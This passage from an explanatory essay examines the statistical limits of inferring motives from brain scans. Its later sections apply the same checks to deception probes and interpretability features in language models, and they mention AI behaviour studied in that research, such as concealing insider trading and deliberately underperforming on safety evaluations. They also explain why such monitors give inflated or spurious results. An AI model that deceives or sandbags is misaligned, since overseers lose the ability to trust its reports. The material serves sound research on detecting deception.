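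The same applies to lesions and stimulation. Cutting the optic nerve causes blindness, but differences between healthy optic nerves may have nothing to do with how well people read. If stimulating a region makes people keep more money for themselves, the region influences that choice, but the region may not be unusual in people who are selfish in daily life.

### Traits that may have no single brain counterpart

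All of these designs assume that there is a relationship to find. In a comment on Marek's paper, Winkler, Pine and Linke argued that this may be false for complicated traits and psychiatric symptoms. They noted that the correlations in all three of Marek's datasets clustered around zero, and saw no evidence that the effects were in the same parts of the brain across datasets. They had previously found that similar symptoms can go with quite different changes in brain connectivity.

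If half of anxious people have unusually strong connections between two brain regions and half have unusually weak ones, the average difference from people without anxiety could be zero. In that case, scanning 50,000 people would estimate the difference more precisely, but the estimate would still be close to zero.

A trait can also combine several tendencies. Suppose a selfishness questionnaire adds up ten unrelated ones, such as greed, distrust, and indifference to strangers, each contributing equally. If a brain signal correlates at 0.3 with greed and not at all with the rest, its correlation with the total score is 0.3/√10, or about 0.095. Detecting the correlation with greed would take about 85 people, compared with about 870 for the total score. A larger sample would estimate the weaker correlation more precisely but wouldn't make it larger. A more reliable questionnaire wouldn't help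 much either, because people can answer consistently about a mixture of things.

Winkler and colleagues go too far if they mean that complicated traits have no measurable link with the brain. Marek's team predicted crystallized intelligence (roughly, accumulated knowledge) in new people with a correlation of 0.39, and the link between connectivity and general cognitive ability appeared in both datasets in the exchange with Spisak. Their argument is stronger for mental health and personality, where predictions are weaker. Even there, a failed prediction could mean that the questionnaire is unreliable, the scan too short, or the sample too small. Winkler and colleagues call for better measures of the brain and behavior, and they don't object to also collecting large samples.

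### Matching the claim to the design

The table gives the approximate number of people needed to test different claims about selfishness, assuming 80% power at p < 0.05 unless otherwise noted. The correlations of 0.16 and 0.06 are the benchmarks from Marek's data. The numbers for pain and cognitive ability are the best cases available, so a study of selfishness would probably need more people.

| Claim | Suitable design | People needed |
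|---|---|---|
| A region responds more when people win money for themselves than for a charity | Everyone does both, and the researchers choose the region in advance | 15 for a large effect (d = 0.8), 200 for a small one (d = 0.2) |
| One person's scan shows which of two choices they are about to make | Many scanning runs, with a decoder tested on held-out runs | 1, plus several more to see whether others are similar |
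| A brain pattern shows when people in general are in a particular state | A decoder trained on changes within people and tested on new people | About 20 to train it in the case of pain, then separate studies |
| Stimulating a region makes people act more selfishly | The same people with real and fake stimulation | As in the first row |
| A person's brain changes as they become more selfish | Two or more scans per person, with changes within people estimated separately from differences between them | Depends on how much people change |
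| Selfish people have a different whole-brain pattern | Cross-validated prediction, then a test in a separate sample | 200 in each sample for cognitive ability, over 1,000 for most traits |
| Selfish people respond differently in one region | One correlation in a region chosen in advance | 300 if r = 0.16, 2,200 if r = 0.06, and perhaps half as many with only high and low scorers |
| Selfish people differ somewhere in the brain | A search with correction for 77,421 tests | 1,300 if r = 0.16, 9,400 if r = 0.06 |

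## Deciding what a sound association says about a motive

Suppose a study of selfishness has passed every check so far. The researchers chose the brain region in advance, scanned enough people, and found a correlation of 0.16 with scores on a selfishness questionnaire, which held up in a second sample. The association is real, but people usually want to use such a result to draw conclusions about one person, such as that a particular donor gave money for selfish reasons.

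### How often a correlation is right about one person

The simplest prediction is to guess that people with an above-average signal are above average on the trait. If both measures follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the guess is right with this probability, where the arcsine is in radians:

½ + arcsin(r)/π

Kennaway (1998), in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction*, gives an equivalent formula, which we can derive from geometry. A trait score that correlates at r with the signal behaves like r times the signal plus √(1 − r²) times independent noise. If we plot each person's signal on one axis and noise on the other, the points scatter evenly in all directions around the center. One line through the center separates high signals from low ones, and another separates high trait scores from low ones. The angle between the lines is arccos(r), and the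 guess is wrong for everyone who falls between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees out of 180, so the guess is wrong for a third of people.

The last column of this table shows how many people have a signal so extreme that the guess about them is at least 95% reliable.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Guesses that are right | People with a 95% reliable guess |
|---|---|---|---|
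| 0.16 | Strongest replicated single brain feature (Marek) | 55% | Practically nobody |
| 0.39 | Whole-brain prediction of crystallized intelligence (Marek) | 63% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.88 | Circular correlation with distress at rejection | 84% | 37% |
| 0.99 | Hypothetical | 95% | 81% |

Even if a brain signal had a correlation of 0.88 with a trait, which Vul and colleagues found implausible, a guess from it about whether someone is above or below average on that trait would be wrong for about one person in six. Kennaway shows that the odds are the same for guessing which of two random people scores higher.

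Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, divides people into thirds instead of halves. With a correlation of 0.15, someone in the top third on one measure has a 39% chance of being in the top third on the other, a 33% chance of being in the middle third and a 27% chance of being in the bottom third. So most people with a signal in the top third would not be in the top third for selfishness. For someone with a signal in the middle third, the three outcomes are almost equally likely.

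Weak correlations can be useful for decisions about large groups. In one of Mõttus's examples, conscientiousness correlates at 0.25 with job performance, and an employer who hires from the most conscientious third of applicants raises the share of high performers from 33% to 44%. The employer benefits even though most of those hires are not high performers. This benefit doesn't justify a claim about one person's motive, because being right about other people doesn't make up for being wrong about that person.

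### Whether a group result holds within each person

A relationship across people can even run in the opposite direction within every one of them. Suppose we measure three people three times each, and record their brain signal and how much money they keep for themselves:

| Person | Signal | Money kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

Across all nine measurements, the correlation between the signal and the money kept is 0.8, but each person keeps less money when their own signal is higher. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from a rise in person 2's signal that person 2 was becoming greedier.

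Comparing people with themselves avoids this problem, but the average change may not hold for everyone. In the earlier example of winning money, the signal rose by 2 units on average with a standard deviation of 2.5. If that spread reflects real differences between people and not just noise, the signal falls in about 21% of them. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) document published studies in which analyzing each person separately led to different conclusions than the usual group analysis did. A claim about one person therefore needs enough trials from that person to show the effect in their own data.

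### Reasoning backward from a brain region

Researchers often make claims about motives without using a trait score. They find that a region is active during a task, recall that other studies linked it to some mental process, and conclude that their participants were using that process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference. In one of his examples, people in an economic game could punish players who had cheated them. The dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, was active when punishment was effective, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another, the striatum of mother rats responded more to suckling pups than to cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

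The inference is not logically valid. Even if reward always activates the striatum, other things may activate it too. Poldrack argued that such activity can still be evidence, and that its strength depends on how selective the region is. He estimated this for Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that researchers associate with language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons:

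| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). Someone who thinks beforehand that a task is equally likely to involve language or not should update as follows after seeing the activity:

P(language | active) = (0.191 × 0.5)/(0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

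The ratio of the two rates, the Bayes factor, is about 2.3, which is weak evidence. The starting probability of 0.5 is also generous, because researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes that their task doesn't directly manipulate, and these are less likely to be present. If the starting probability is 0.2, the same activity raises it only to 0.36.

These figures are for a cube 20 mm wide. With a 4 mm cube the Bayes factor rose to 4.5, and with a 40 mm cube it fell to 1.7. Poldrack concluded that smaller regions give stronger evidence, and noted that the region researchers usually call Broca's area is about the size of a 28 mm cube. The 4 mm figure is probably the least precise, since a small cube contains fewer reported activations.

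The anterior cingulate cortex, where the social-rejection study found its correlation of 0.88, is a well-known case of failed reverse inference. *When fixing problems kills personal development* describes how many papers took activity there as a sign of mental conflict, until researchers found that physical or mental effort activates it without any conflict. Lie detection has a similar weakness. According to *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, many researchers assume that lying takes more effort than telling the truth and look for the extra blood flow. But an honest person who is trying to remember something difficult also makes an effort.

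### Defenses of reverse inference

Some researchers came to treat every reverse inference as a fallacy, but Poldrack (2013) said in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* that he had never claimed this. He was responding to Hutzler, who had argued that the method works well if researchers calculate the probabilities for one particular task. For example, if a region is active during a certain reading task almost only when people process a word's meaning, activity there in a new study using that task is good evidence of the same process. Poldrack accepted the analysis but objected that researchers rarely use reverse inference this way. They mostly use it when they don't know what to expect from a task, and then they have no earlier studies of that task to calculate from.

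In *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish two uses of reverse inference. In the weak form, brain activity suggests a hypothesis worth testing. In the strong form, brain activity is a reason to accept the hypothesis. This seems to me the most useful distinction in the debate, because weak reverse inference is hard to object to. The study of punishment gave a good reason to test whether people enjoy punishing cheats, for instance by seeing how much they would pay to do it. Problems arise when a paper's discussion section presents a weak reverse inference and a news report repeats it as a strong one.

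Researchers have also tried to make the strong kind more reliable by training decoders on many studies at once. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* argues that conclusions from a single study may apply only to the task it used, and that decoding across studies can show which mental processes a pattern of activity implies. Neurosynth, a popular tool, compares a brain map with automatic summaries of the literature for 1,307 terms. *Fronto-thalamic networks and the left ventral thalamic nuclei play a key role*, a study of stroke patients, used Neurosynth partly because Broca's area is also involved in working memory and in processing actions and music.

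These tools replace a researcher's selective memory of the literature with a count, but they can only return categories that someone has put into them. Poldrack raised this objection to his own calculation, because his database had categories as broad as "attention" and "reasoning". A researcher has to infer a motive such as wanting to look generous from several broader categories, each of which fits many other states of mind.

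Evidence from behavior can help by raising the probability of the process before anyone looks at the brain. Poldrack's example is a study of moral dilemmas by Greene and colleagues. Brain activity suggested that personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save others, engage emotion more than impersonal ones. People were also slower to approve of the act than to reject it in personal dilemmas, but faster in impersonal ones. The researchers took this as a sign of emotional conflict.

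### What the working-memory signal was tracking

An association can be real and still come from something other than the trait the researchers name. Marek and colleagues found an example in 844 people from the Human Connectome Project who did a working-memory task, which requires holding information in mind for a short time. Activity in the dorsal attention network, a set of regions involved in directing attention, correlated with cognitive ability at 0.34, about twice the best replicated correlation for connectivity at rest.

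However, accuracy on the task correlated at 0.54 with cognitive ability. After the researchers removed the part of each person's ability score that task accuracy could predict, the correlation with brain activity fell to 0.14. The same network's connectivity at rest had a correlation of 0.11.

We can work out how closely the activity followed performance. If a is the correlation between activity and task accuracy, the remaining correlation is:

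(0.34 − 0.54a)/√(1 − 0.54²) = 0.14

This gives an a of about 0.41, so the activity was more closely related to how well people did in the scanner than to their general ability. Someone who lost concentration or misunderstood the instructions would have had both a lower score and a different brain response.

Removing task accuracy may also remove too much. Working memory is part of cognitive ability, so some of the drop from 0.34 to 0.14 probably reflects ability itself, and the true association may lie between those values. Even so, the task score would be a better way to assess a person than the scan. By the formula for guessing the correct half, the task score would be right 68% of the time and the brain signal 61%, and the task doesn't need a scanner.

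A signal for selfishness could have the same problem. If selfish people try harder to win money in the scanner, activity in a region that responds to effort will correlate with selfishness, and so will the number of button presses.

### A deception decoder that also detected selfishness

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of problem directly in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*. Their 33 participants saw two ways to divide money with another person, for example $10 for themselves and $7 for the other, or the reverse. The participant sent a message to the other person, who then chose an option without seeing the amounts. In the deception task, the message said which option would earn the other person more, and it could be false. In the control task, the payoffs were the same, but the message only said which option the participant preferred, so a selfish message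 was not a lie.

The researchers trained a decoder on the deception task and tested it on people left out of the training. It distinguished a person's average brain image for lying from their average image for telling the truth in 26 of 33 cases (78.8%). In the control task, the same decoder distinguished selfish choices from generous ones in 23 of 33 people (69.7%).

With so few people, a difference of three is too small to show whether the decoder did better on lies. In a more direct test, the decoder did no better than chance at telling lies from honest selfish choices. It had passed a fair test on new people, but much of what it detected was selfishness or something that goes with it, such as the discomfort of breaking a social norm.

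Lee and colleagues corrected the decoder by removing the part of its weights that predicted choices in the control task. If b is the list of voxel weights and C lists how strongly each voxel varies with selfishness in the control task, the corrected weights are:

b − ((C · b)/(C · C)) C

For two voxels with b = (2, 1) and C = (1, 1), C · b is 3 and C · C is 2, so the corrected weights are (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). In this example, selfishness raises both voxels equally, and that rise no longer affects the decoder's output.

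On single trials, the corrected decoder separated lies from truths almost as well as before, with an area under the curve of 56.0% compared with 56.6%. Given a lie and an honest selfish choice, it would rank them correctly about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. So there seems to be some signal specific to deception, but it is far too weak to show whether a particular statement is a lie. The correction also removes only what the control task contains. If people worry about getting caught when they lie but not when they state a preference, the corrected decoder may be detecting that worry.

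### Information a decoder can find and information the brain uses

Even if a decoder detects only the mental state of interest, that doesn't show that the decoded activity produces the state. In *What Decoding Can't Do* (2021), Weiskopf distinguishes predictive reverse inference, in which brain activity is a reliable sign of a mental process, from functional reverse inference, in which the activity carries out the process. He argues that many decoding studies have evidence only for the first but draw conclusions about the second.

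One of his reasons is that decoders succeed in too many brain regions. Researchers in one study could decode whether people had been rewarded from 30% of all voxels, across almost every major part of the brain. Few people would conclude that all of those areas process reward. Regions that control attention, movement or heart rate can receive information about a win without helping to evaluate it. Lee and colleagues could decode deception from the left occipital pole, which handles vision, but not after they removed the signals shared with the control task.

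Another reason is that a decoder's weights are a poor guide to which voxels matter. Suppose voxel A contains a signal of +1 when a person plans to add and −1 when they plan to subtract, plus noise that it shares with voxel B:

| Plan | Voxel A | Voxel B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Add | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Subtract | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Subtract | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The best decoder gives B a weight as large as A's, although B's values are the same for both plans. B is useful only because subtracting it cancels the noise in A. A researcher who assumes the weights show where the brain stores its plans would wrongly include B.

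Weiskopf's most basic objection is that classifiers are not built to find causes, and work equally well when the thing they predict caused the data. Haynes and colleagues' decoder shows that the prefrontal cortex contains information about whether a person plans to add or subtract. It doesn't show whether the person would have chosen differently if the activity had been different.

Disrupting a region with brain stimulation can help show whether it influences deception specifically or selfish choices in general. Suppose stimulation during the game that Lee and colleagues designed lowers the share of false messages from 55% to 45%. If selfish messages in the control task drop by the same amount, the region influences selfish choices in general. If they don't drop, its role is more specific to deception.

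Stimulation affects all the activity in a region, so this result would not prove that the brain uses the particular pattern the decoder found. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because the stimulation may have been too weak or other regions may have compensated.

### What stood in for the motive

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so every study uses a substitute label, usually a questionnaire score, an instruction from the experimenter, or a choice. A decoder or correlation can only link the brain signal to that label.

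Mõttus reports that two questionnaires for the same personality trait typically correlate at about 0.70, so they place a person in the same third of the population only 58% of the time. Self-ratings and ratings by someone who knows the person well correlate at about 0.50 and agree on the third 49% of the time.

How much a questionnaire's error matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose a brain signal correlates at 0.16 with a selfishness questionnaire, and the questionnaire correlates at 0.5 with actual selfishness. If the other influences on the questionnaire are random noise, the signal's correlation with actual selfishness is 0.16/0.5 = 0.32. But those influences might include how willing people are to admit to selfishness. If the signal tracks only that willingness, its correlation with actual selfishness is zero. Both cases produce the same 0.16 correlation with the questionnaire,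 so scanning more people can't distinguish them, but measuring selfishness in a second way, such as by observing how people divide real money, might.

Telling participants when to lie avoids these errors, because the experimenter knows when they are supposed to do it. But *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* points out that someone who lies on instruction never has to choose between telling the truth and gaining something from a lie. The label therefore shows that the participant followed an instruction, and the participant may have had no motive to deceive. The instruction can also make certain items stand out. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a briefing for lawyers, describes a 2008 experiment by Hakun and colleagues that found brain activity whenever the item designated as the "lie" appeared.

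A decoder trained on lies people were told to tell may not work on a criminal suspect, who has a motive, faces serious consequences and may sincerely misremember what happened. US courts have been skeptical of brain-scan evidence. *fMRI and Lie Detection* reports that in 2012 a federal appeals court upheld its exclusion in a fraud case, United States v. Semrau, and a Maryland judge refused to admit it in a murder trial, although it might have helped the defendant.

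Free choices are closer to real motives, but people can make the same choice for different reasons. *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* counts a true message as deceptive if the sender expects the other person not to believe it. A study that labeled messages only as true or false would count this kind of deception as honest. Lee and colleagues reduced this risk by telling senders that people follow the suggestion 78% of the time, which makes the truth a poor way to mislead someone.

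Random errors in labels make a decoder look worse than it is. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the decoder correctly identifies the motive 75% of the time, its measured accuracy will be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65%. Consistent errors are more dangerous because the decoder can learn them. If a study labels every large donation as generous, including those people made to impress others, a decoder could score well on held-out data by detecting the size of the donation.

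### Applying the check to one donation

Suppose a woman gives $100 to charity and someone claims that her brain scan shows a selfish motive. The evidence is her response in the region whose activity has a replicated correlation of 0.16 with scores on a selfishness questionnaire. Her response is 1.5 standard deviations above average, higher than about 93% of people's.

Her expected questionnaire score is 0.16 × 1.5, or 0.24 standard deviations above average. The 95% range for her actual score runs from 1.7 standard deviations below average to 2.2 above. The chance that she is more selfish than average, by this questionnaire, is about 60%, up from 50% before the scan.

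Even if she had a high score, it would describe how she usually answers questions about herself, and selfish people sometimes give out of sympathy. To support a claim about this donation, researchers would need to compare her brain activity across many donations that differ in motive. They could let her give in public on some trials and in secret on others, and train a decoder on her own data. They would also need a control task in which people watch her make choices unrelated to charity, since otherwise the decoder might detect only that she was being watched.

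By then they would already know how much she gives when nobody is watching, which is better evidence than any decoder output about whether she gives to impress others.

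## Applying the same checks to signals inside AI models

Researchers also look for motives inside language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They record a model's internal activity and report signals that it is deceiving someone or pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. A reliable signal would be valuable because a model that was good at deception might behave well whenever anyone was watching. The methods closely resemble brain decoding, and most of the checks need little adjustment.

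### Activations, probes and features

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called activations. The model's layers update these lists in sequence, and the model uses the result to choose the next token. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer produces 131,072 activations for every token, about as many as there are voxels in a brain scan.

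A probe is a decoder trained on a model's activations. Researchers typically run the model on honest and deceptive examples, take the activations from one layer, and fit one weight per activation. The probe then gives any new response a score. As with any decoder, only its performance on examples outside the training set counts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. With 64 features per activation, the 4,096 activations become 262,144 features, of which perhaps 32 are active for any one token. Researchers, or another language model, read the passages where a feature is most active and write a description of it, such as "insults" or "lying". Anyone who then searches all the features for one that correlates with deception is in the same position as someone searching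 a brain for a signal that correlates with selfishness. In 100 prompts, the best of 262,144 unrelated features would correlate with the label at more than 0.4 by chance, if the features varied independently.

Several later studies of deception build on a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). Goldowsky-Dill's team instructed a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then presented a simple statement of fact as the model's own answer. They trained the probe to distinguish the two instructions from the model's activations. When they tested it on more realistic situations, such as a simulated trader concealing its use of inside information and a model deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation, the area under the curve was above 0.96.

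### The best of 32 layers

Suppose researchers train a probe at each of a model's 32 layers. They score all 32 on the same 100 prompts, half honest and half deceptive, and report the best layer. If the probes are no better than chance and independent of one another, each will get 50 prompts right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The highest of 32 independent scores is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer should get about 60% right.

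For a layer that the researchers had picked in advance, a useless probe would reach 60% only about 3% of the time, so the result looks significant. With 32 layers, at least one useless probe would score that high about 60% of the time.

Real layers inflate the score less because they are not independent. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives and passes the sum on, so neighboring layers have similar activations and their probes tend to get the same prompts wrong. If all 32 probes gave identical answers, the best one's expected score would stay at 50%. If the results of any two layers correlate at 0.75, the gain from choosing the best layer is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), or 0.5, and the best layer should reach about 55%. Researchers rarely know this correlation, but they can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on different prompts from the ones they use to score it.

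The choice of layer can also be less meaningful than it looks. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. In the 34-layer version, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from layer 1 to layer 32. Many layers evidently worked about equally well, so the result doesn't support the claim that the model represents deception at one particular depth.

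Researchers choose more than the layer. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2, an earlier Google model, varying the layer, the training facts, the tokens used, and the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions. The wording accounted for 70.6% of the differences in performance, and the layer for 2.7%. For this kind of probe, a reader should mainly ask how the researchers chose the instructions.

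They compared three ways of choosing, using ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses:

| Instructions used to train the probe | Mean area under the curve |
|---|---|
| The original pair | 0.689 |
| The pair that did best on separate examples | 0.721 |
| The best pair for each dataset, chosen after scoring | 0.797 |

The third row comes from running every candidate on the test data and keeping the best one. Natarajan and colleagues say so and call the figure a ceiling. The candidates were 23 pairs of instructions, most about a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. For every dataset, at least one beat the original pair. That alone is weak evidence of a real improvement, because if all 24 pairs differed only by noise, the best of the 23 would still beat the original on all ten datasets about 65% of the time.

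Some of the gains are too large to be noise alone. On a dataset where the model contradicts a fact it has learned, the original pair scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, and a pair about lying under pressure scored 0.697. In further experiments with artificial data, instructions matched to a known type of deception often beat the original pair, with no selection after the fact. The improvement is probably real but smaller than the gap between 0.689 and 0.797.

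### Prompts from the same template

Researchers seldom write thousands of prompts by hand. They write a few templates and fill in different names, products and amounts. Suppose they have 20 templates with 100 variations each, and the model lies mainly in ten of them. If they split the 2,000 prompts at random, every template will appear in both the training set and the test set. A probe can then learn to recognize a template, such as one about a faulty used car, and mark every test prompt from it as deceptive. The EEG models that recognized individual patients had the same problem. The remedy is also the same, and here it means keeping all the prompts from one template on the same side of the split.

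Natarajan and colleagues' results suggest how much testing within one dataset can inflate a probe's score. When they trained and tested a probe on the same dataset with an 80/20 split, the area under the curve was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. The original probe, which wasn't trained on any of these datasets, averaged 0.689 on them. Part of the gap is the real benefit of training on the right kind of deception, but part may come from quirks that the prompts in one dataset share, and the 80/20 test can't separate the two.

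Holding out templates isn't enough if the label comes from the wording. In Kumar's main dataset, the model answers factual questions after being told either to be honest or to give false answers, and every answer after the second instruction is labeled deceptive. But the model answered correctly anyway in 29% to 41% of those cases. The probe didn't distinguish these failed lies from real ones. In the 34-layer model, its area under the curve was 0.998 for real lies and 0.999 for failed ones.

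Kumar points out that the probe could be detecting an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, or just the presence of the instruction. The second explanation is simpler and would also explain the near-perfect scores, since it is easy to detect which of two instructions came first.

The same probes were fragile when the style of the text changed. Kumar had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate, childlike and sarcastic, and the probe for the largest model fell to chance. When the training data included four of the styles, the probes worked almost perfectly on the other four, with areas of 0.979 and 0.983 in the two models tested. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data, not a lack of signal. That seems right about style, but the models were still instructed to deceive in these tests, so the result doesn't show whether the probes would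 detect deception that wasn't instructed.

Kumar also tested each probe on other kinds of deception. This table shows the area under the curve for the largest model:

| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

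The score of 0.15 means that the probe ranked an honest answer as more deceptive than a dishonest one in 85% of pairs. It had probably learned something that goes with deception in the first dataset and with honesty in the third, such as the tone or length of the answer. Kumar takes these scores as a sign that large models represent different kinds of deception separately, but if the representations were merely separate, a probe should score about 0.5 on an unfamiliar kind.

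### Thousands of prompts, one model

A study that gives 2,000 prompts to one model resembles a very long scan of one person, so it samples fewer subjects than a brain study with 40 people. It can give a precise answer about that model, which may be all a company wants to know about its own product, but it can't show that language models in general have the signal. If we test one randomly chosen model and find the signal, we can be 95% confident only that at least 5% of models have it, and researchers don't choose the models they study at random.

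A large number of prompts can also make the evidence about a single model look stronger than it is, because prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If a study uses 2,000 prompts, with 100 per template and a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same template, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.2, or 20.8. The sample is then equivalent to about 96 independent prompts, so the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point if all 2,000 prompts were independent.

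Results for the original deception probe changed a lot from one model to the next. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported areas under the curve above 0.96, including on deliberate underperformance. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same instructions on Gemma 2, it scored 0.518 on a dataset of deliberate underperformance, barely better than guessing. The examples may also have differed, so the change of model is not the only possible cause.

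Some findings hold in a second model. Natarajan and colleagues repeated their analysis with Llama 3.3, a much larger model from Meta, and the wording of the instructions again accounted for 71% of the differences in probe performance. Kumar's four models are a weaker replication because they are four sizes of one product and share the same design. Both 2026 studies used open models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are not direct evidence about the strongest commercial systems now in use.

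Further training can also change a model enough that it counts as a different subject. A probe that works on one version of a chatbot needs to be tested again when the company updates the chatbot, even if the name stays the same.

### Finding sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

Researchers can check a brain analysis by running it on a dead fish or on voxels from the nose. With a language model, they can run a better check by replacing its learned weights with random numbers. The randomized network has the same design and processes the same text, but it has learned nothing.

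*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the fish in the scanner. The researchers fed 300 IMDb movie reviews to a randomized version of BERT, an early language model. They averaged the activations over each review and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive or negative. Several combinations of activations passed p < 0.05. The team had deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, which they expected would remove these results. But a simple probe trained on the same activations also had better-than-chance cross-validated accuracy, which the missing correction doesn't explain.

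The probe works because a random network still passes on information about which words it received. Suppose it randomly turns "great" into (3, 1), "awful" into (1, 4) and "movie" into (2, 2). The average for "great movie" is (2.5, 1.5), and for "awful movie" it is (1.5, 3). The first number minus the second gives +1 and −1.5, so a probe with weights +1 and −1 separates the good review from the bad one. The probe has learned from its labels which random numbers go with which words, without the network having learned anything about opinions.

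Méloux and colleagues propose testing every result against randomized copies of the model. Researchers run the whole analysis on the trained model and on, say, 100 copies, then calculate p as in a permutation test, with the randomized copies in place of shuffled labels. Twenty copies are enough to reach p < 0.05, since the lowest possible p with 20 copies is 1/21, or 0.048.

They tried the test on three tasks, each with 100 randomized copies of the model. On sentiment, tested with 1,000 reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on the randomized copies, although the later layers came closer. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the randomized copies. The last task was to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name, using a small model called Pythia. Here they randomized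 only the layers above the model's learned list of word representations. That list by itself explained about 45% of the variance in location. With random layers above it, the figure fell to about 38%, while with the trained layers it rose slightly. By the final layers, the difference between trained and random was clearly significant.

If the trained BERT doesn't beat the random copies, it may still have learned something about sentiment, but this probe, on these reviews, can't separate what the model learned from what was already in the words. The same control would suit the deception probes, because the words "honest" and "deceptive" in an instruction would produce different activations in a random network too.

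### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Méloux and colleagues argue that random copies solve only part of the problem. They distinguish four kinds of failure, which the table applies to a deception probe:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, or on uncorrected tests | The best of 32 useless layers scores 60% |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly | One weight per activation can't capture a signal that depends on combinations of activations |
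| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two probes score the same in testing but disagree about a new response |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The study measures something other than what it claims | A probe detects an instruction to lie, and the study claims that the model intends to deceive |

Ordinary statistics can deal with the first problem, and randomized networks can deal with much of the last. The researchers consider the third the most serious because more data may not help.

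Their example is a system with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If we switch off B, the output still equals the input, so A seems to be the whole mechanism. If we switch off A instead, B seems to be. Both explanations are equally simple and fit the system's behavior perfectly on both inputs. To test them, we have to set A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, so the explanation that only B matters is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the other explanation in the same way.

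In that system we know which components to change, but a language model has thousands of candidate components, and researchers don't know in advance which changes would distinguish between the explanations.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomized control to sparse autoencoders. (A transformer is the design most language models use.) They trained autoencoders on Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights.

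They scored the features with a common automated method. A large language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then uses that description to judge whether the right words are marked in new passages. If it is usually correct, the feature counts as interpretable. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. As a further control, the researchers fed the model fresh random numbers for every word, and the scores fell to roughly chance.

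A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues did find that random and trained models differed in how many different words activated each feature. In the random models, most features responded to only one or a few words in every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. A feature that responds only to the word "lie" would be easy to describe and get a high score, but it would be useless for detecting lies.

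Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual average scores may not reveal whether autoencoders find more in a trained model than in a random one. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more. Two earlier studies did find a clear difference. In one, autoencoders were much better at extracting meaningful structure from chess games when the underlying network was trained. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is a poor guide to language because its useful concepts aren't as rare as most words. In the other study, automated scores easily distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random models among their smallest networks.

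Other objections apply to the whole line of criticism. One is that researchers will fix each faulty method as they find its faults, without a general statistical framework. Méloux and colleagues reply that the fixes so far, such as held-out data and random baselines, are themselves statistical and that researchers have introduced them one case at a time. Another objection is that a network does run some particular algorithm, so a correct explanation must exist. They don't dispute this, but say the evidence must still single out that explanation. Some engineers care only whether a tool works in practice. Méloux and colleagues share that attitude and point out that a practical benchmark without a control can also mislead.

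They accept that their framework is unsuitable for exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. A feature labeled "deception" can be a good reason to run an experiment, just as activity in a brain region can.

### What counts as a deceptive answer

All these checks assume that researchers know which responses are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers mostly don't know this. Their paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

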